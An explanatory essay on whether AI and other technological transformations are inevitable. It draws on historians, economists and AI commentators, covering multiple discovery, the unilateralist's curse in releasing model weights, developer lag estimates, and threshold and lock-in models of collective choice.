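# Do separate individual choices make a technological transformation inevitable?

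## What the claim of inevitability says

Technological inevitability is the idea that a technology will come into use no matter what particular people decide. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have argued over it for most of a century, and much of the argument now concerns artificial intelligence. A few companies are trying to build machines that could do most human work. People who work for these companies, or might, have a personal reason to ask whether staying away would change the result.

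The question is hard because a technology develops only through people's choices, yet the resulting transformation can look like something nobody could have prevented, afterwards and sometimes even at the time. A graduate joins a laboratory because the problems are interesting, an investor puts in money because a rival has, and a firm buys software because it costs less than overtime. Each could have done something else, and none of them decides on a transformation.

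Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on this problem and later directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that history is not simply the sum of what everyone tries to do. When someone pushes in one direction, he said, the rest of the system may push back just as hard or may amplify the push. His examples are regularities that no one person's effort seems to disturb. The number of transistors on a chip grew so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead, and the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their prewar growth paths within a decade of the devastation of 1945. These trends don't always give people what they want. The spread of farming probably left the median person in worse health for thousands of years, which is hard to explain if history is just the sum of people's intentions.

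### Four claims under one word

A claim that a technology is inevitable may be about arrival (somebody will build it sooner or later), timing (nobody can move the date much in either direction), form (which version people build and what they use it for), or distribution (who gains and who loses). Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another, and much of the dispute over AI comes from people shifting between them.

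In his interview with Dafoe, Rob Wiblin contrasted two views of the electric car, which existed a century ago. The extreme view is that the world could have gone electric then, and the moderate one is that early investment might have brought practical electric cars five or ten years sooner. Both views accept that electric cars would arrive eventually. Dafoe thinks that timing is often fairly tight, and gives AI as an example. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal settings little by little to reduce its errors, long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. The breakthrough therefore could not have come much earlier. It was also unlikely to come much later, because once computing is cheap any doctoral student can try the experiment. This is a good argument that the breakthrough would probably come within a certain period,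 but that period could still last years. Ten years is short in a history of industrialisation but long for a legislature trying to write rules or a worker trying to retrain.

On form, an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, distinguishes the wide use of AI, which is already a fact, from its results, which will depend on the uses people design. Form and distribution can be hard to separate. Dafoe gives the example of the straight boulevards of Paris, which he says served largely to let cavalry reach rioters quickly. Paris would have had streets in any case, but their layout helped determine who could control them.

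In *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (Altman heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT), a post of April 2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely focuses on who would gain and lose. He expects machines that replace human labour to favour the people who own and develop them, along with employers and the richest nations, at the expense of nearly everyone who works for a living. Whether such machines are inevitable is a separate question. A reader could accept Lovely's account and still think the machines were coming, or think them certain to come and regard the division of the proceeds as an ordinary political fight over taxes and ownership.

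### How separate choices combine

Whether many separate decisions could produce a different result depends on how they are related. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a certain machine, and each, deciding on its own, has a one in five chance of choosing to build it.

If the ten laboratories decide independently and each declines with a probability of 0.8, two of them build the machine on average. The probability that all ten decline is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. The probability that at least one builds it is therefore about 89 per cent, even though each one will probably decline.

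If the laboratories instead watch one another, and each joins as soon as any other has begun, the probability that the machine arrives is still 89 per cent. But all ten are building it when it arrives, and the average number of builders rises from two to nearly nine. Influence in this example increases the number of laboratories that build the machine without changing the chance that any of them starts.

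Suppose instead that the laboratories ignore each other but reason from the same facts in the same way, so they always reach the same answer. Then either all ten build the machine or none does, and the chance that it arrives falls to one in five, the same as if there were only one laboratory.

An outside observer may find it hard to tell imitation from like-mindedness, since in both cases everybody does the same thing at about the same time. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. If laboratories imitate each other, the outcome depends heavily on whoever moves first, and an agreement not to be first might restrain all of them. If they merely think alike, restraining one doesn't affect the others, but an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest. The entrepreneur Luke Drago describes something close to like-mindedness in *Technocalvinism*, an essay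 from late 2025. He remarks that many smart people see that one technology makes another possible, and he finds it unsurprising that they then invent the same thing at once. Real research fields mix all of these patterns, which the word "inevitable" obscures.

### Determinists, constructivists and the scale of the evidence

The older scholarly dispute began with writers who saw constraint nearly everywhere. In the 1950s the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote that *la technique*, the search for the most efficient method in every field of life, had slipped out of human control. He thought people still make choices, but they do so under pressure and choose the efficient method. In the 1970s the American political theorist Langdon Winner also wrote about technology out of control, but he allowed that societies might drift from one unintended consequence to the next, following neither a fixed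 path nor anyone's plan.

Technological determinism is the usual name for the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than people's choices do. A person could hold either of these ideas without the other. Someone might think that the order of inventions is nearly fixed but that societies are free to use them as they like, or that the order is open but societies have little freedom in how they use inventions.

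In the 1980s, a generation of sociologists studied how particular machines came about. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle. Athletic young men of the 1870s found the high-wheeled model thrilling, partly because it was dangerous, while women and older riders considered it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups were in effect judging different machines, and that the low bicycle with air-filled tyres became the standard design through a contest among them that engineering alone could not have settled. This school became known as social constructivism, the view that people's interests, ideas and conflicts decide which technologies are built and what form they take.

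Constructivists also objected to determinism on moral grounds. On this view, when experts talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, as if it is simply on its way, they deny citizens the chance to want something else. Dafoe began his doctoral studies in a strongly constructivist department at Cornell. Colleagues told him that determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar defended. He replies that people who hope to steer history will waste their effort unless they know where the system will resist change.

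Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, used the term "technological momentum" for a technical system's growing resistance to change as money, skills and institutions become tied to it. Society largely shapes a system when it is young, but the system increasingly shapes society as it matures. After builders spread American cities out for the car, for example, it became very hard to recover dense centres for people on foot. On Hughes's account, people can have a choice about a technology in one decade and almost none a few decades later. Dafoe accepts the mechanism but suspects that people overuse it. He thinks many technologies that seem to have won because of an early lead were simply more practical than their rivals, and would have won even if a rival had led early.

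Dafoe observes that scholars who study technology close up, through interviews and the records of particular decisions, tend to conclude that individuals and ideas made the difference, while those who compare whole societies over centuries tend to find that such choices were constrained. He illustrates this with an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers have shown that wind raises ripples, and others that thrown rocks do. Then an eccentric colleague who has travelled the world reports that the water always stands highest when the moon is overhead, but cannot explain why. The others would be wrong to dismiss the finding, because the tide is real even though they will never discover it by studying ripples. *Dilemmas of Determinism*, a survey of the dispute among historians of technology, also traces part of the disagreement to the scale at which scholars work.

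The comparison shows that a long-run pattern can be real even if it wasn't visible in any of the meetings where people made the decisions. Dafoe still has to explain what causes the pattern, and he proposes military and economic competition. The comparison is weaker as a guide to conduct, because people, unlike water, change their plans when they expect a technology. The long-run and close-up views also suit different claims. Centuries of data may persuade us that every rich society ends up with electricity, but it takes close-up history to explain why it arrived in a particular decade and who owned the power stations. AI has no long-run record to examine. Lovely notes that deep learning, the technique behind current systems, started to work really well only in 2012.

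### The argument that AI's course is already set

People have still applied the long-run view to AI, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) do so more boldly than most in *The future of AI is already written*. They call the choice between AI agents that take over entire jobs and AI tools that help people do them a false one. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain. People can put obstacles in the water, but these will only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

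Their argument starts from what they call the tech tree, in which every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. The order of discovery therefore follows from the nature of the problems. They cite inventors who independently arrived at the same device, and societies that developed apart for millennia yet came to resemble each other. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, a grid of streets, currency, a tax bureaucracy and a standing army. They infer from such similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They think AI advances also come soon after they become possible. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

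A fixed order of discovery would not by itself show that people must build what they discover. Barnett and colleagues also claim that societies can forgo a technology only when they have a tolerable substitute for it. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas also generate electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many states built them. Human cloning is an apparent counterexample, but Barnett and colleagues argue that one generation of abstention is weak evidence because cloning would need many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge.

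They put AI in the same category as weapons. A machine can in principle do any task, so a country that declines to use AI will fall behind all the others. They argue that tools that assist workers will not satisfy the demand, and give the example of cleaning a room. A room still needs a cleaner even if the cleaner has a better vacuum, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms on their own. In their view, full automation will win because it removes the human bottleneck, and each of us can only hasten it or wait while others bring it about. They recommend hastening it, for the sake of medical cures and material abundance.

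Measured against the four claims, this thesis is strong on whether a technology will arrive and what form it will take, but much weaker on when. Barnett and colleagues say that regulation may delay a technology, and their advice to hasten automation would be pointless if its date could not change. The three steps also don't determine who will own the robots. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still work to slow the change or to influence how societies share its proceeds.

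The authors also have a commercial interest in automation, having founded the company Mechanize in April 2025. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) measures the company's potential market by the world's wages, about 60 trillion dollars a year. Mechanize sells AI developers simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and receives grades that steer its training. Its stated long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. The essay on inevitability closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the claim that automation will happen anyway could reassure engineers who have doubts about such work.

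### The argument that it is still open

Lovely thinks the unprecedented amount of money behind the effort to replace human labour is the best reason to believe it will succeed, and so the best reason to think it inevitable. He writes that he first had to persuade himself that anyone could stop it. He was persuaded by the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning President Reagan towards arms control, and by how quickly public concern about AI has grown. He now calls stopping "ambitious, but eminently achievable", and by July 2026 he was arguing that slowing down would not be enough.

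Lovely sees the choices as being made by a small group of people with very large backers, whom a political majority can constrain, whereas Barnett and colleagues see a stream. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of his book in Jacobin, notes that odd alliances have already formed on the subject. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, agrees with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay proposing international limits on AI, calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". It would hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level and leave a large industry free to build applications below that limit. These proposals aim to prevent the technology from arriving at all, at least in its most powerful forms.

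Drago disputes the Mechanize argument step by step, mostly on the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take. He agrees that inventions depend on earlier inventions. But at any given level of knowledge, he says, people decide what to work on next, and nobody needs to build a bigger arrow before building a bigger shield. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, although they built long paved roads, so an efficient solution can go unused for centuries even when its basic idea is known. He sees the recent history of AI the same way. Google chose to publish the research behind today's language models, donors chose to fund OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although, by his account, most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. If he is right that the field is now decades ahead of where it would otherwise have been, a handful of decisions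 had a large effect on timing.

Drago also proposes an alternative. Governments and investors supported renewable energy until it could compete, and he wants the same support for AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them: models controlled by a single user, cheap systems that small firms can run themselves, and powerful tools for narrow scientific problems. He too has a stake, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing the first of these. Part of his case is also out of date. In 2025 he could point out that autonomous agents were still unreliable while assistive tools were already useful. By September 2026, Jacobin's reviewer was describing a software engineer whose colleagues ask, whenever they are stuck on a problem, why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which then solves it in minutes.

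That need not mean the end of the job. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) expects radically different jobs and a great deal of adaptation, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, moving from capable machines to full automation will take longer than the cleaning robot example suggests, and people will make many decisions along the way.

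Drago also accuses Mechanize of acting as if it doesn't believe its own thesis, since nobody needs to recruit people to bring about something inevitable. Mechanize's answer is that it is recruiting to make the transformation happen sooner. But this concedes that the date is a matter of choice and that those who bring it forward are responsible for doing so.

His charge that the thesis cannot be proved wrong is harder to answer. Whenever people have left a technology alone, defenders of the thesis can reply that its advantage was not decisive. Human cloning is close to such a case. To make the thesis testable, someone would have to specify beforehand how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive, then look for cases in which people gave up such an advantage.

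## Many people attempting the same invention

A technology can arrive even if it gives no one a decisive advantage, as long as enough people are trying to make it. If n groups work independently on the same problem and each has a probability p of solving it, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier example of ten laboratories.

A group changes the outcome only if it succeeds and all the others fail, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1), where p is each group's chance of success and n is the number of groups. When p is 0.2, a group working alone adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. One of ten groups adds 2.7 points, and one of thirty adds about three hundredths of a point. Each group still has a one in five chance of making the invention, so its members can correctly believe that they could well succeed, even when they have almost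 no effect on whether anyone does.

The formula assumes that groups fail for separate reasons. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, describes an exception in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs filed for its own, but he almost certainly could not have built a working device with the materials of the time. Another hundred inventors in 1926 would have been limited by the same materials.

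### What one withdrawal costs in time

One team's withdrawal may delay an invention even when it barely changes the chance that the invention arrives. Suppose ten teams work independently, each with a steady success rate of 0.2 a year, so a team working alone would need five years on average. Their rates add up to 2 a year, so the first success comes after six months on average. If one team withdraws, the combined rate falls to 1.8 a year and the average wait grows to 0.556 years, about 20 days longer.

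Teams rarely contribute equally, though. If one team supplies half of the combined rate, its withdrawal cuts the rate to 1 a year and doubles the wait to a year. In general, when a team with a share s of the combined rate leaves, the wait becomes 1/(1 − s) times as long. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how much one team's withdrawal would delay the invention.

Losing a team causes a longer delay when the problem is harder. Ten equal teams with a combined rate of 0.1 a year face an average wait of ten years, and losing one of them adds more than a year. The wait grows by the same proportion as in the six-month example, but a year might be long enough to pass a law.

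### Multiple discovery as the normal case

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on a single inventor.

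Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, took the idea further in 1961. He held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog essay on his work). On this view, a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. The chemist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings unpublished when he died, and other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

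Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support of their claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously when the conditions are right, but Merton was more cautious. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed, so they cannot tell how many capable people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton was arguing against officials who wanted to save money by eliminating duplicated research. He warned that if they funded only one or two teams per problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

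He also tried to reconcile multiple discovery with the existence of genius. He proposed that a great scientist does the work of many lesser ones, each of whom would eventually have made some of the same discoveries. In the delay calculation, the genius supplies a large share of the combined rate, so without that person others would still make the discoveries, but later.

The psychologist Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, summarises his studies of whether chance alone could produce lists like those of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. His model treats the number of people who make each discovery as random, with an average of μ. If the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events, the probability of exactly k discoverers is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. With an average of one, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, another 37 per cent have one,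 18 per cent have two, and 8 per cent have three or more.

Simonton found that a Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the lists. In a later analysis, the fitted models implied that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made, so the lists that had seemed to demonstrate inevitability were compatible with many failures. He concluded that progress in science and technology is largely indeterminate, and that luck matters too much to support the theory of the indispensable genius either. When he tested the rival explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the times.

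But the figure of a third depends on the model, because nobody can count unmade discoveries. Simonton ran simulations with different assumptions about how researchers hear of each other's successes and failures. The simulations all produced the same distribution of multiples but gave different numbers of unmade discoveries. The historical lists of multiples therefore can't show how many discoveries go unmade, which is the number that matters most to the argument.

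More recent data also cast doubt on the independence that the simple formulas require. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They agree with Merton that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, but they found a much longer tail than a Poisson distribution allows, with a few discoveries having a great many discoverers, and they report that the multiples are not independent. But according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), several papers may displace an older one together either because rivals found the same thing or because one team spread a single breakthrough over several papers.

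### How often somebody else would have done it

A list of discoveries made more than once shows that independent discovery is possible, but not how common it is. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, estimates the rate using studies that start from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5 per cent would be beaten by the end. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, and two economists used these records to find that separate teams had been working on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. Disputes at the American patent office over who invented something first suggest a far lower rate, around 0.02 per cent of patents.

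Clancy then asked what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years, so by this estimate most discoveries would be delayed at least that long.

Potter reached a very different result by studying major inventions. He took about 190 of them, made between 1800 and 1970, from a list on Wikipedia and looked for other people who had pursued each one. In 105 cases somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one effort had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The legal scholar Lemley puts the proportion higher still. He writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds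 of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often began with a laboratory accident.

The two sets of figures are compatible if important problems attract more people, and the protein database suggests that they do. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it goes undiscovered for twenty years is 12 per cent. He compares knowledge to a tree with a secure trunk, but with branches and twigs that could have grown in other places.

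He thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand, since few people will be working on them. Potter doubts that this is a serious risk, because his list includes discoveries, such as electrical induction, whose value became clear only later, and the rate of multiples is still high. But he admits that this is weak evidence, since a list of historic inventions leaves out any that the world missed.

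Periods when scientists lost contact provide a better test. During the First World War, citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and Clancy reports that the two sides' papers grew less similar in subject each year. If the next discovery were always obvious, the separated groups should have kept making the same discoveries. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such questions. Yet the arrival of Soviet results doesn't seem to have transformed American mathematics as a whole, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results.

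### When the invention is not quite the same, or nobody wants it

All of these counts depend on what people mean by the same invention. Potter treats Charles Parsons's steam turbine of 1884 as a multiple because Gustaf de Laval had built one in 1882, although the two turbines were of different types. Even the famous case of the telephone is unclear. Barnett and colleagues describe Elisha Gray's design as almost identical to Alexander Graham Bell's, but Potter was unsure whether Gray had seriously tried to develop a telephone or had only described one. Michaël Bikard, who used citations to find more than 10,000 pairs of matching papers in biomedicine, acknowledges in INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs match more closely than others.

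Loose similarity between inventions is enough to support the claim that a technology would have arrived without a particular inventor. If Parsons had never been born, the world would very probably still have had steam turbines. But loose similarity is poor evidence of what form the technology would have taken, since another inventor's machine might have suited different users or given a different firm control of an industry.

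Other ideas were available long before anyone used them. The historian Joan Bromberg found that the components of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter, in an article that (Roughly) Daily excerpts, suspects that such long waits are common. Hero of Alexandria had a simple steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone used steam to drive a mill. The economist Robert Heilbroner mentions Hero's engine in *Do Machines Make History?*, but he thinks such delays concern how a society receives a machine and do not directly undermine the idea that inventions come in a fixed order.

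The wheeled toys of ancient Mexico are the most disputed example. Some historians say the region had no carts because it had no animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Aztecs already used slaves to carry goods. He adds that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. The llama argument is weak because the Incas lived thousands of kilometres from the makers of the toys. The handcart argument is stronger, though a porter can climb steps and narrow paths that a cart cannot.

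The two explanations have opposite implications for inevitability. If carts were of little use without oxen or horses, then Mexico lacked a precondition and the theory still holds. But if handcarts would have been worth building, every precondition was present for centuries and the invention still did not come. On either account, hardly anyone seems to have been trying, and when n is close to zero, the formula for many attempts gives no reason to expect even a simple invention.

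### When one willing actor is enough

Someone who attempts an invention may fail, but once the invention exists, it takes only one willing person to release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give the example of a team of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or it might help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too dangerous, but one member disagrees and describes the work at a conference, so the discovery becomes public despite the others' objections.

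A harmful release can happen even if everyone involved is careful and well-meaning. Suppose that a release would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that each person who could carry it out estimates its value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. One person will mistakenly judge the release to be beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. If five people estimate independently and any of them can act, the chance that at least one does so is 58 per cent, and with ten people it is 82 per cent. The most optimistic estimate determines whether the release happens, and the more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to be above the true value. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

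Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the group as a whole would choose. Group members can share their evidence or vote. Someone who cannot consult the others can still reason that acting will make a difference only if everyone else has held back, and that they may have had good reasons to do so. Following this advice could also prevent a beneficial release, if one bold person would have acted but a cautious majority would not.

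In AI the closest parallel is the release of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned from training. Once other people have downloaded them, the developer cannot take them back. If several companies have models that could help someone cause serious harm, only one of them has to release its weights for the public to have such a model. The calculation probably exaggerates the danger when developers rely on the same safety tests, because they will then make similar errors and adding another developer changes little. But using the same tests offers no protection if the tests are wrong. Developers also disagree because of their commercial interests, and better evidence would not resolve those disagreements.

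### How quickly AI developers match each other

Dafoe argued to 80,000 Hours that, in the case of neural networks, cheaper computing lets more people try an experiment, so the combined rate of success keeps rising. Suppose the rate starts at 0.01 a year and doubles annually. The median date of the breakthrough is then 5.6 years away, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it comes between 2.2 and 7.7 years from the start. If the rate were constant and the median the same, the 90 per cent range would run from five months to 24 years. Growth in the number of people trying is enough to produce the fairly narrow window that Dafoe describes.

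This growth also makes the date harder to change. If half of the researchers in this example refused to take part, and half of all newcomers did the same, the median date would be delayed by only about a year, the time the remaining half would take to double. If the rate were constant, the same refusal would double the wait.

The history of machine learning fits this picture reasonably well. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), the architectures that came to dominate the field in the 2010s emerged from several laboratories at nearly the same time after a long dormant period. But the argument works best for ideas that a doctoral student can test. Training one of today's most capable models costs far more than a university department can spend, so the number of serious attempts depends on how many organisations can raise the money.

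Those organisations follow each other closely. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that models with openly available weights trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. The two estimates cover different sets of models, since Meta and other American companies have also released weights. Both rely on benchmark scores, which may make a follower look closer than it is in ordinary use.

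A short lag is weaker evidence that no developer is indispensable if the followers caught up by copying the leader. Potter met the same difficulty in his historical cases. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made, so he might never have begun without Goodyear.

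The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has elements of both. OpenAI presented the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It published few details and hid the model's full reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot released comparable models on the same day, each with a paper describing how it had used reinforcement learning. The two companies may well have worked independently, but both knew what OpenAI had achieved and roughly how. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

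Followers can also learn from published research and from employees who change companies, and they can tell which line of research to fund even from just seeing that something works. The measured lag therefore shows how long a lead lasts after the leader has revealed a result, not how long the others would have taken if the leader had never tried. They would probably have taken longer, unless the leader's researchers and investors had moved to a rival, but the benchmark comparisons don't show how much longer.

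## How career choices reinforce one another

The formulas for repeated invention take the number of people trying as given. In practice, people look at where others are working before they decide what to work on. A student who chooses the subject with the best teachers and the most jobs gives the next student a little more reason to choose it. Thousands of people can end up working on one problem this way, even though many would have picked something else if they had chosen independently.

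### How one person's threshold changes the size of a crowd

The sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will act too. Granovetter places it at the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. His main example is a riot, where the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter as the crowd grows. But he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on what others do, including strikes, migration and going to college. A school leaver whose classmates all go to college feels their influence, and will also have to compete with them for jobs.

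Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows this way until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the window would still break, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, so the riot would end with one participant. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

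Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. The share at the next step is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r.

Granovetter imagines how newspapers would report the two events, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. They would blame the full riot on a crowd of radicals, and the single broken window on a troublemaker who acted while solid citizens watched. He warns against inferring what people want from what a group does, and this applies to professions too. A crowded field may be full of people who would happily have followed their friends into another one, while many people who are drawn to a neglected field may be waiting for somebody else to start.

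This extreme sensitivity depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, allowed people to make mistakes. When L per cent of the group has joined, a person with threshold T joins with probability 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where a larger m means fewer mistakes. They simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25 per cent and the level of variation among members at which Granovetter's results are most erratic. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups joined almost completely and the rest stalled. When people made mistakes about 3 per cent of the time, every group eventually joined, most within 25 rounds, because someone at some point acted before enough others had.

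Groups of ten remained hard to predict even with mistakes, while groups of 1,000 all joined within about ten rounds. If real people behave like this, a single missing enthusiast will rarely keep many graduates out of a field for long. Half a dozen colleagues deciding whether to leave and start a company are more like a group of ten, and one person's hesitation might stop them. However, neither model measures real behavior. Granovetter offered no empirical test, and someone who has already joined can't easily tell us how many others had to join first.

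### Why the leading field keeps growing

Thresholds don't explain why people gather in one field rather than another. The economist Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled that kind of choice for technologies such as steam and petrol engines for cars. These technologies have increasing returns, which means that they improve, and so become more attractive, as more people choose them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway if its neighbours use the same one. Careers often have increasing returns too, since a large field offers more employers, more colleagues and better shared tools.

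In Arthur's model, two types of people, R and S, arrive in random order and choose between A and B. An R person gets a_R + r·n_A from choosing A and b_R + r·n_B from choosing B. The terms a_R and b_R measure how much the person likes each option, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each one, and r is the bonus that each of those people adds. R people naturally prefer A, but they will choose B once its lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. S people naturally prefer B, but they will likewise choose A once its lead is large enough.

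Suppose that graduates are choosing, one after another, between artificial intelligence and climate modelling. Half of them value AI at 10 points and climate modelling at 7.5, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each person already in a field adds one point to its value. As long as neither field leads by more than two people, everyone follows their own taste. Suppose the first five graduates prefer AI, climate modelling, AI, AI and AI, in that order, so that AI has four people and climate modelling has one. The sixth prefers climate modelling, which is now worth 10 + 1 = 11 points to her, but AI is worth 7.5 + 4 = 11.5, so she chooses AI. Her choice widens AI's lead, and everyone after her chooses AI too.

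Before that point, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. On average it takes nine arrivals for one field to get three ahead, and either field is equally likely to do so. An observer who knew everybody's tastes could be sure that one field would eventually attract all newcomers, but could only guess which. Without the bonus, each field would end up with about half of the graduates, because early chance differences would average out.

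The winning field may also be the worse one. Suppose each climate modeller adds two points to the value of climate modelling, while each AI researcher still adds only one to the value of AI. If the first three graduates all prefer AI, which happens one time in eight, the fourth will find AI worth at least 10.5 points and climate modelling worth at most 10. When the hundredth graduate arrives, AI is worth 109 points to someone who likes it. If everyone had gone into climate modelling, that field would be worth more than 200 points to anybody. Yet nobody gains by switching alone, because a field with no one in it is worth at most 10 points. This is lock-in, a state in which people stay on the chosen path because they would lose too much by leaving it, even if another path would have been better.

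In Arthur's simplified model, adopters cannot wait, choose only once and do not try to guess what later adopters will do. The bonus also grows forever, though he acknowledges that both options can survive if it levels off. Real fields do become crowded, since a professor can supervise only so many students, and someone who enters a popular subject late may find that others have taken the best problems. However, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of the work, adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the tendency toward lock-in, since people may join a field before it is ahead because they expect it to win.

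### The dispute over typists and their keyboards

It is much harder to establish whether real markets get stuck on inferior choices, and economists have debated this mainly using the example of typewriters. In the early 1870s the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its metal arms from jamming. The result was nearly the modern QWERTY layout, named for its first six letters. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rivals were already finding ways to avoid jams. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

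David, an economic historian, traces QWERTY's dominance to the typists' training. When touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in most offices. Few employers would pay to retrain a typist who could then take the new skill to another firm. Manufacturers could change their keyboards more cheaply than typists could retrain, so they adopted QWERTY. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". He cited wartime experiments by the US Navy, in which the extra speed of a keyboard designed by August Dvorak supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

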